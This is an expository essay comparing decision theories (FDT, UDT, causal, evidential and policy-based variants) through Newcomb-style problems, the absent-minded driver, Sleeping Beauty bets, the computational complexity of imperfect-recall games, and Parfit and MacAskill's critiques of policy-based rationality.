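*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, resembles UDT but puts more weight on what exactly the agent controls. This is the output of a mathematical function, which a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it may compute as well. In Barnett's simplified notation, the expected utility of an action a is

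EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

where F is the output of the decision function and o ranges over outcomes. CDT uses the same operation but applies it to the physical act, leaving predictions and copies unchanged. If the agent instead sets F, everything that depends on F changes with it.

The difference is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. A CDT agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. An FDT agent sets the output for both twins at once, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. If the agents aren't identical and their choices match only 90% of the time, the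 FDT agent values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time.

FDT still lacks an account of what it means to suppose that F has a different value. A fixed function with a fixed input has only one output, just as 7 times 8 has only one value. To evaluate any option that it will not take, the agent has to ask what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, and Barnett argues that FDT could therefore recommend anything. Suppose that the function returns a, which is worth 10, and that b is worth 5. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that F = b. This contradicts the fact that F = a, so the agent can "prove" that b is worth 20, and FDT would then recommend b.

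This argument relies on Barnett's reconstruction of FDT, in which everything that follows logically from the supposition counts as a consequence of the choice. Defenders of FDT can reject that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, so supposing that F = b changes the prediction but not the rest of mathematics. They regard the remaining problem as technical rather than philosophical, but the arrows still need a justification. An arrow from F to an exact copy of the agent is natural. If the other player runs a different program that has always given the same answers so far, it is much less clear whether its answer would change with the agent's.

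FDT requires an agent to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues argue that no one can yet say, even in principle, what observations or experiments would reveal this. By contrast, one can estimate the probabilities that EDT needs by watching similar agents make the same decision. For CDT, one can run a randomised experiment that assigns actions to similar agents, provided that no predictor can foresee the assignment.

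The older theories have such problems too. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A complete description of that world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined, so EDT cannot evaluate those actions. The agent can avoid this by remaining uncertain about what it will do, but Soares and Fallenstein find that unsatisfactory.

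The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz emphasises another feature of FDT, which is that the agent doesn't condition on what it sees when it evaluates its options. In transparent Newcomb, the agent evaluates taking both boxes by supposing that FDT recommends it. The predictor would then probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty, so the agent assigns a low value to taking both boxes even though it can see the million. UDT shares this feature, which doesn't depend on supposing mathematical falsehoods.

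### Two axes instead of a ladder

MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features. They add a node for the agent's *decision rule* to a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a problem with one decision, the decision rule is the same as the agent's policy. Arrows run from the rule to the agent's action and to anything that predicts the agent. They then classify theories along two axes.

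One axis concerns dependence. Evidential theories condition on the choice, causal theories set it by intervention, and functional theories also set it by intervention but use a graph that includes logical dependence. The other axis is updateful or updateless. An updateful theory evaluates actions given the observation, and an updateless theory evaluates rules without conditioning on it:

Updateful evidential (EDT): E[U | action, observation]

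Updateful causal (CDT): E[U | do(action), observation]

Updateless evidential: E[U | rule]

Updateless causal: E[U | do(rule)]

The two functional theories use the causal formulas with the logical graph. What most people call FDT is the updateless one. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky and Soares's version chooses only the output for the current observation, as UDT 1.0 does, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as choosing a whole rule. The six theories behave as follows:

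| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, large box full | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

CDT, EDT and FDT can be ranked, because CDT gives the less profitable answer in all three problems, EDT in one and FDT in none. EDT and updateless CDT can't be ranked against each other in the same way, since EDT does better with the twins and updateless CDT does better in transparent Newcomb. Each results from a different change to CDT, and either change is enough to make an agent take one box in the original Newcomb problem. That problem, although the most famous of the three, therefore can't be used to tell which change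 matters.

EDT isn't always an improvement on CDT either. In a problem known as *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. A predictor who knows whether there are termites sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by paying $100. For an EDT agent who has received the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying does nothing to the termites. With a perfect predictor, the policies have these values ex ante, as *UDT1.01* calculates:

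Pay: 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −199

Refuse: 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100

CDT comes out ahead. Updateless EDT also refuses, because before the letter arrives, the owner's policy is no evidence about termites.

On the updateless side of the second axis, the agent evaluates rules instead of actions and also stops conditioning on what it observes. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are needed. An agent that evaluates rules after seeing the full box already knows that the million is there, so it will choose a rule that takes both boxes. The policy-evidential agent of Everitt, Leike and Hutter evaluated rules but still conditioned on what it saw, so it took both boxes after looking.

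Wyeth's action and policy levels correspond roughly to this second axis. Moving from CDT to EDT changes the dependence, and moving from EDT to FDT changes the treatment of observations. Arranging the theories in this single sequence leaves out half of the possible ones.

Updateless EDT and FDT give the same answers throughout the table. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it doesn't require a theory of logical dependence. They think the two differ only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the *smoking lesion*, where a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Barnett counts this problem against updateless EDT, because a policy of not smoking would be evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion but wouldn't prevent cancer.

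### Causal theories that choose policies

Barnett proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*, which keeps every arrow in the graph physical. If πₐ is the policy of taking action a in the current decision problem, then

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(policy = πₐ)) · U(o)

The policy is now a physical cause of both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem without supposing anything mathematically impossible. But the theory has to specify which physical thing the policy is. Barnett identifies it as the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code or some arrangement of a person's neurons. The initial state of a deterministic universe also determines what the agent does, but it doesn't implement that procedure, so the agent doesn't choose it.

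Whether the twins cooperate therefore depends on how they came to share an algorithm. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it without error. The writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, and changing it changes what both do, so they cooperate. Now suppose the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to write the same algorithm independently. Each agent's policy is then its own student's design, and changing one design doesn't affect the other, so the agents defect. An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases.

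The whiteboard also shows that the table's entry for updateless CDT with twins depends on where the agent intervenes. MacDermott and colleagues have the agent intervene on the result of compiling its own source code, which doesn't affect its twin. Barnett's agent would intervene earlier, on the shared code, and cooperate.

The same issue arises in a blackmail case that Barnett takes from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 unless it pays $100. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself so that it never pays. If r is the probability that the researcher releases the virus, an ordinary CDT agent expects to lose 150r if it modifies itself and 100r if it doesn't, so it doesn't. According to Barnett,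 Soares and Fallenstein think a policy-based causal agent would do the same, because the researcher already has the copy. Barnett replies that the original code is the policy, so choosing a policy of refusing to pay causes the researcher not to release the virus, and the agent loses nothing.

It is not always obvious what counts as part of a policy. Barnett worries that the lesion in the smoking problem might count because it influences whether the agent smokes. The agent would then treat the lesion as something it could choose, and would refrain from smoking. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but admits that the general boundary between a policy and its influences looks "worryingly arbitrary".

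An agent that chooses a policy must also settle how to treat observations that come after the policy exists. In counterfactual mugging, a policy-based causal agent would refuse to pay if it held the coin fixed at tails, but would pay if it treated the coin as still random. Barnett favours the second approach but admits to having no compelling argument for it in this case. Support for this approach comes from Derek Parfit's example of a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will take the traveller home in return for a promised reward on arrival, but can tell whether the promise is sincere. An updateful agent would have no reason to pay once home, so the driver leaves it in the desert. An agent that disregards its safe arrival when choosing would pay, so the driver takes it home. The two cases are not quite alike, because the traveller who pays has been rescued, while the agent who pays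 on tails gets nothing in return.

An agent also cannot assume that it has always followed the best policy. In another of Barnett's examples, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. The agent can't remember whether it preregistered and thinks the probability is p. Joining is then worth

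50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

so it should join only if p is at least a half. If the agent chose a policy for both years and assumed that it had followed it, it would join however small p was. Barnett avoids this by having the agent choose a policy only for the current decision.

Meacham's *cohesive expected utility theory*, which Barnett also discusses, goes to the other extreme. Its aim is that agents should never act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. An agent chooses a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem it could ever face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its utilities and the available acts. The value of a strategy π is

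EU(π) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) Σₒ Cᵢ(o : π) · U(o)

Each Cᵢ is a set of initial beliefs that the agent might have had before it had any evidence, and P(Cᵢ) is the probability that it had them. Meacham deliberately leaves the colon ambiguous, so that it can stand for either evidential or causal dependence. In the terms of MacDermott and colleagues, his theory is updateless but leaves open which kind of dependence to use.

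Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why these initial beliefs should guide a present choice. Newcomb's problem seems to require the agent to reason as if from an earlier time, when its policy could still affect the prediction, but the agent can do that without giving up all its evidence. The gym case also looks like a problem for Meacham. A comprehensive strategy covers last year's choice as well as this year's, so the agent will join regardless of p unless its initial beliefs allow that it might not follow its strategy.

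Barnett's and Meacham's theories can disagree about counterfactual mugging. Suppose that the predictor tosses the coin on Monday and someone builds the agent on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the predictor inspects the agent's code, tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. Barnett's agent disregards only what happened after its policy came into existence. The toss came before that, so the agent takes tails as given and refuses. Meacham's agent goes back to its initial beliefs, which give heads and tails equal probability, so it pays. A UDT agent pays if its prior leaves the result uncertain and refuses if its designer had already learned the result and built it into the prior.

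## The absent-minded driver and choice without memory

In counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb, the best policy contains a losing action because a predictor responds to the policy. Forgetting can also create a conflict between the best plan and the action that seems best when the agent acts, even without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein gave the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

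A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this before he sets out.

Game theorists call a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart an *information set*. An agent has *perfect recall* if all the decision points in each information set follow the same sequence of its earlier observations and actions. The driver is an extreme case of imperfect recall, since he can pass through the same information set twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*.

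### The plan made at the bar

A rule of always exiting gives the driver 0, and a rule of always continuing gives him 1. He can do better by leaving each choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

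Randomising seldom has this effect. An agent who picks one complete plan at random can't expect to do better than the best of the plans he is choosing from. The driver gains because he randomises separately at each exit, which gives him a chance of continuing at the first and turning off at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that without absentmindedness some plan with no random element always does at least as well as any randomised plan.

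### The view from an exit

Now he reaches an exit. He knew that he would, and his preferences haven't changed, but he needs a probability for its being the first one. In every three trips under his plan, he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average. His credence that this is the first exit is therefore

1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5

Suppose that he is deciding only what to do here, and that he will follow the plan at the other exit:

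Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Suppose instead that he is choosing a new probability p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. With the same credence of 3/5,

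V(p) = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping p at 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he abandons the plan.

He can't settle on 1/3 either. Under that plan he would reach the second exit less often, so his credence that he is at the first would rise to 3/4, and the same calculation would then give 1/2. The only plan he would not revise is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar, less than tossing a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time consistent* if no other plan for the rest of the problem looks better at any information set the agent reaches. The driver's only time-consistent plan is different from his only optimal plan.

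The calculation that leads to 1/3 assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any exit he has already passed and will follow the new one from here on. That makes sense if he is reconsidering for the first time. But if reaching an exit makes him reconsider, he presumably reconsidered at the earlier exit too. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility requires states of the world that don't depend on the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he does at the first.

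### What the driver controls

The journal that published the problem also published a set of replies. In one of them, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but that there is no paradox. At an exit, he determines only what he does there. He will reason the same way at the other exit, but because he forgets, he can coordinate the two choices only in advance. On this view, the correct calculation holds his choice at the other exit fixed, and it gives him no reason to depart from the plan.

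In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by how much they let the driver control. Itzhak Gilboa removes the planning stage and treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The symmetric solution is again to continue with probability 2/3. The agents also have an asymmetric solution, worth 2 on average, in which one always exits and the other always continues. The driver cannot achieve this because he cannot assign himself different roles. Joseph Halpern supposes that the driver reviews his plan only at the first exit. When he does so, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1, which brings him back to 2/3, though Piccione and Rubinstein see no good reason for him to be so sure. Barton Lipman describes an approach that gives the driver control over all later exits, which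 leads to 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that sticking to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they doubt that the theory of rational choice at an exit explains why. They ask what entitles the driver to treat a change of mind as a one-off when the same circumstances will recur. They also think the problem is most puzzling when he has no way to randomise. The best plan is then to continue at both exits. When he reaches one, he gives each exit a probability of 1/2, so turning off is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if his action at the other exit is held fixed. A plan to exit isn't stable either, since he would know he was at the first exit and could continue, then turn off at the second to get home. Aumann, Hart and Perry's defence of the plan therefore requires the driver to have a coin or something like it to randomise with.

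### Thirders, halfers and their decision theories

The driver's probability of 3/5 is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where he is in a course of events rather than about which course of events is taking place. The best-known puzzle about such beliefs is the philosopher Adam Elga's *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, and after tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. *Thirders* hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of all awakenings follow heads. *Halfers* hold that it should stay at 1/2, because she already knew she would wake up.

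Bets show why the right answer may depend on the decision theory. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Accepting every time is a bad policy, because tails brings two losses:

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45

A halfer who uses CDT considers only the bet in front of her, values it at 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 and accepts. Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet of this kind as an objection to halving. But a halfer who uses EDT takes her acceptance as evidence that she accepts at every awakening, so she values accepting at −0.45 and refuses. A thirder who uses CDT values the single bet at −0.30 and also refuses. A thirder who uses EDT counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her stake, so she refuses even a bet that wins $3 on heads, although accepting it would be worth $0.50 ex ante.

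The driver's problem has the same pattern. A halfer's credences leave the probability of each whole trip unchanged and divide it evenly between the exits on that trip. Each pairing has one stable probability of continuing, which follows from the same formulas:

| Decision theory | Self-locating belief | Stable probability of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
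| EDT | Halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT | Halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The evidential halfer does the same calculation at the exit as at the bar. He was certain to reach an exit, so the trips keep their original probabilities, and he treats a change in his choice here as a change at every exit. He doesn't need to randomise to be consistent. With no coin available, he compares 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting and continues.

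Halving also removes an oddity that Grove and Halpern noticed in thirding. A driver who thirds values his plan at 4/3 at the bar but at 1.6 as soon as he reaches an exit, so he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit. An evidential halfer values the plan at 4/3 throughout.

### What the theorem guarantees

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that the two successful pairings work in general. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate the result. A policy is stable under CDT with thirding if, at every information set the agent reaches, no single action would do better while the agent follows the policy at every other visit. It is stable under EDT with halving if no other probabilities of acting would do better when the agent uses them at every visit to that information set. Then:

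- every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with halving;
- every policy that is stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding.

The causal half of this may seem surprising, since a causal agent ignores the link between its choices, but the slope of the ex ante utility explains it. Let c be the driver's probability of continuing and e his probability of exiting, so that U = 4ce + c². At the optimum, the slope is 4c = 8/3 in the direction of exiting and 4e + 2c = 8/3 in the direction of continuing. A thirder who uses CDT values each action at 8/5. He visits 5/3 exits per trip on average, and 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3, which matches the slope. For a very small change of policy, the effect of changing it at both exits is the sum of the effects of changing it at each one alone. Thirding gives the right sum because it weights each exit by how often he visits it.

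Larger changes can have effects that this sum leaves out, so the converses fail. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a player chooses left, centre or right, and after going left faces the same choice again without knowing they have already made it. The player later chooses between X and Y. They get 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, 1 for going right the first time and then choosing Y, and 0 otherwise.

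| Policy | Value | Stable under CDT with thirding | Stable under EDT with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A causal agent who plans to go to the centre can't gain by changing one choice, because getting the 5 requires two changes. An evidential agent can change both at once but still stays with "right, then Y", because leaving it requires changes at two different information sets. The theorem therefore shows that an agent already following the best policy has no reason to leave it, but not that an agent reasoning at each decision point would find that policy. Even the driver's plan is stable only because he is indifferent between his two actions, so CDT gives him no positive reason to continue with a probability of exactly 2/3.

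The evidential result also depends on which other choices the agent's choice is evidence about. The agent in the theorem treats a choice as evidence only about other visits to the same information set. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015), Conitzer constructs a series of bets that an evidential Beauty will accept although together they guarantee a loss. The bets work whether she is a halfer or a thirder, but only if her choice is evidence about what she would do with different, "symmetric" information.

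### Ordinary forgetting and the cost of finding a plan

Forgetting can cause trouble without absentmindedness. Suppose a player sees how a fair coin lands and can either stop, winning 2 after heads or 1 after tails, or go on. A player who goes on forgets how the coin landed and has to name it, winning 3 for correctly naming heads, 4 for correctly naming tails and nothing for a mistake. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and always say "tails", which wins 3 on average. On seeing heads, the player would rather go on and say "heads", winning 3 instead of 2. But after forgetting how the coin landed, the player will say "tails" and win nothing.

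Piccione and Rubinstein consider an optimal plan of this kind time inconsistent because they let the player revise the later choice too. Battigalli (1997) objects that the player cannot change a later choice if they won't know about the change when they get there. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone may be able to pass on an order without the information behind it, as when an officer who can see the battlefield tells the artillery to fire without saying why. Whether the plan is consistent therefore depends on whether the player can remember a decision after forgetting the reasons for it.

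The trouble is milder if the agent forgets only their own past actions. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) describes a class of problems, *A-loss recall*, in which the time-consistent plans are exactly the ex ante optimal ones and an algorithm can find one efficiently. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this efficiently solvable class. It also shows that, without absentmindedness, any problem of imperfect recall can be transformed into one where the agent has forgotten only their own actions. But the transformation can't always be efficient unless a large family of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions.

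That is because finding the best plan is *NP-hard* once the agent can forget, so a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. With perfect recall, a single agent's best plan takes only polynomial time to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single information set and at most three moves. The ex ante utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, as 4p − 3p² was for the driver, and any polynomial is the utility of some problem with imperfect recall. Choosing a plan is therefore as hard as finding the maximum of an arbitrary polynomial.

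Stable policies under CDT with thirding are easier to find. At a stable policy, no small permitted change has a positive first-order effect, so a program can search for one by repeatedly making small changes that raise the policy's value. This search is still hard in the worst case, though probably less hard than finding the optimum. Deciding whether any stable policy reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

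These results matter for software designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over in emergencies but may not store information about the human driver, and a recommendation program running separately on many phones. If every copy of that program shows its user the same content, its designers learn very little, so each copy should randomise. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to several players. They argue that AI and team agents should judge a change of action by its effect on ex ante utility, even if they can change only their current action. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out the driver's problem by assuming that players always know how many actions have already taken place, which would tell the driver which exit he had reached.

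Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, study agents who may choose not to remember because computation lowers their utility. Under assumptions they call natural, choosing a strategy in advance leads such agents to the same solutions as reconsidering it at each information set.

### Treating a prediction as another visit

The theorem applies when choices are linked only through repeated visits or exact copies of the agent, and the agent can randomise independently each time. A predictor who simulates the agent meets these conditions, which is why the causal agent in Wyeth's version of Newcomb's problem could take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far the approach extends to other kinds of predictors and twins.

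They begin with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The agent can suppose that the predictor tosses a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. Heads leads to one visit and tails to two, as in Sleeping Beauty, so a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $333,333 from filling the box and an expected loss of $667 from leaving the $1,000. The net gain is $332,667 per visit, or $499,000 over an average of 1.5 visits, which is exactly the ex ante advantage of one-boxing.

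A twin may depend on the agent in a less simple way. In another example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose on two separate awakenings without remembering the other. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

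This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea would assign a probability of 1/7 to being real. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, the best policy ex ante is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and CDT with these beliefs permits this policy.

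Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any differentiable dependence. But if a tiny change in the agent's policy can change someone else's behaviour discontinuously, there are cases in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT compatible with the best policy. The beliefs themselves are also open to question, because Theodora need not be simulating anyone, and Dorothea may know that. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could still identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, because only behaviour or function should matter. A causal theorist who rejects that suggestion can accept all the mathematics and still defect.

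## Whether the best policy makes each of its actions rational

A causal theorist and an updateless one can agree on every number in a problem and still disagree about what a rational agent does when the time comes to act. The disagreement is easiest to follow in *Parfit's hitchhiker*, where a traveller is stranded in a desert and the predictor is just a driver who is good at reading faces.

### A ride out of the desert

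Suppose that the driver wants $1,000, which the traveller can pay only after reaching town, and that nobody could enforce the promise. The driver is right 99% of the time about whether a traveller will pay, and leaves behind anyone who seems likely to refuse. For the traveller, staying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. At the roadside, the two policies are worth

Pay in town: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

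Refuse in town: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

In town, the traveller compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. CDT and EDT both take the traveller's arrival as given, so both recommend keeping the money. But a policy of refusing to pay reduces the probability of reaching town from 0.99 to 0.01, so the best action in town is not part of the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this as a case where FDT does better than CDT and EDT.

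Everyone agrees that the traveller would gain from a binding commitment. A device that forced payment would be worth up to $979,010 to someone who would otherwise refuse, and a CDT agent at the roadside would buy it. The dispute is about whether it is rational to pay for a traveller who had no such device and is now safe in town with the money.

### Separate verdicts on the act and the person

One response is that refusing is the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, defends this view under the name *global expected utility theory*. On this view, the right act, character, set of rules or anything else one can evaluate is whichever maximises expected utility. He prefers the causal version, which makes defecting the right act in a prisoner's dilemma. Being a cooperator can still be right if other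 people can tell what sort of person one is or will remember what one did.

Moral philosophers are used to this separation. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people should follow simple rules, such as almost never lying, because they would do worse by trying to calculate. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who has won but players do better by following maxims about rooks and queens. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare how well people would do over a lifetime if they followed each theory. On that reading, FDT is a proposal about which procedure to follow, while CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so it is odd to present them as rivals.

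Wyeth takes a similar view in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. In a universe full of Newcomb predictors, he would design an agent to take one box, but he would take both boxes himself if he knew that he wasn't in a simulation. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, reports from a conversation that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann also thinks the theories answer different questions. On this account, UDT applies EDT's standard to policies instead of actions, which explains why their answers differ.

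### When a good plan is a reason to carry it out

The moral philosopher David Gauthier denied that a policy could be rational while an action it requires is irrational. Under his theory of *constrained maximisation*, as Stephen Darwall summarises it, people should keep any mutually beneficial agreement they can make in a prisoner's dilemma and maximise their own utility everywhere else. Gauthier claimed that this is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful one to believe.

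His argument depends on how well people can read one another. It would be best to seem trustworthy and cheat, but Gauthier thought people too "translucent" for that. Suppose that an agreement is worth 2 to each person who keeps it, 3 to a lone cheat and 1 to anyone who cannot get an agreement. Potential partners are trustworthy themselves, deal only with people who seem trustworthy, and judge correctly with probability t. Then

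Trustworthy: 2t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + t

Ready to cheat: 1 × t + 3(1 − t) = 3 − 2t

Being trustworthy is advantageous if t is greater than two thirds. Gauthier also claimed that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off.

Edward McClennen, a philosopher who studied choice over time, reached a similar conclusion without making agreements central. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and later carries it out because it is the plan, even where they would choose differently if starting afresh. A resolute Ulysses sails past the Sirens unrestrained, and a resolute traveller pays the driver. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards than sophisticated choosers, who have to spend resources on restraints such as ropes.

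### The fatal coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that Gauthier's further step fails. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and has become disposed to carry out threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other responds by becoming disposed to ignore threats, which is a reasonable way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless given a coconut.

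Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. This implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later added that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make one's life go better. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition had already saved the threat-ignorer's life. Acquiring it was still a net benefit, so the revised view also implies that it is rational to die rather than give up the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

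Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. That would deal with the case of the threat-ignorer but undermine the defence of keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but often no longer helps them when the time comes to keep it. Once the traveller is in town, for example, being trustworthy is of no further use to them unless they expect to need another lift.

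Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber already knows what the drug does, so burning them achieves nothing. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational just because it results from a useful disposition.

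Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. MacAskill agrees with the substance but not the label, because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both. Parfit points out that the ordinary self-interest theory, which judges acts by their benefit to the agent, already recommends acquiring the useful disposition. That theory differs from Gauthier's view only on whether the resulting acts are rational.

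Gauthier replied that people who believe it would be irrational to retaliate after a nuclear attack may be unable to form the intention that deters one. Parfit grants that it might then be useful to believe Gauthier's theory, but usefulness isn't evidence of truth. He also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to the original argument, which relied on the self-interest theory's recommendation that people adopt Gauthier's theory. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

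These objections don't refute every policy theory. Gauthier's rule covers any disposition that benefits the agent, including madness, while a UDT agent ranks whole policies and can choose one that doesn't have it burn manuscripts. The coconut case is harder for policy theories to answer. If the other islander can read the threat-ignorer's whole policy, any exception for lapses will encourage more lapses, so the best policy may well be to ignore every threat and accept a small risk of death.

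MacAskill uses a similar case, *Bomb*, against FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. In advance, the expected cost of a policy of taking the left box is 10⁻²⁴ times whatever the agent would pay to avoid burning, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning.

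MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint, *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent who is certain of the situation and of what each action will yield should take the action that yields the most. But a traveller who pays in town violates it too, so anyone who thinks the traveller should pay already rejects the principle. For them, Bomb mainly tests how large a sure loss they think an agent should accept.

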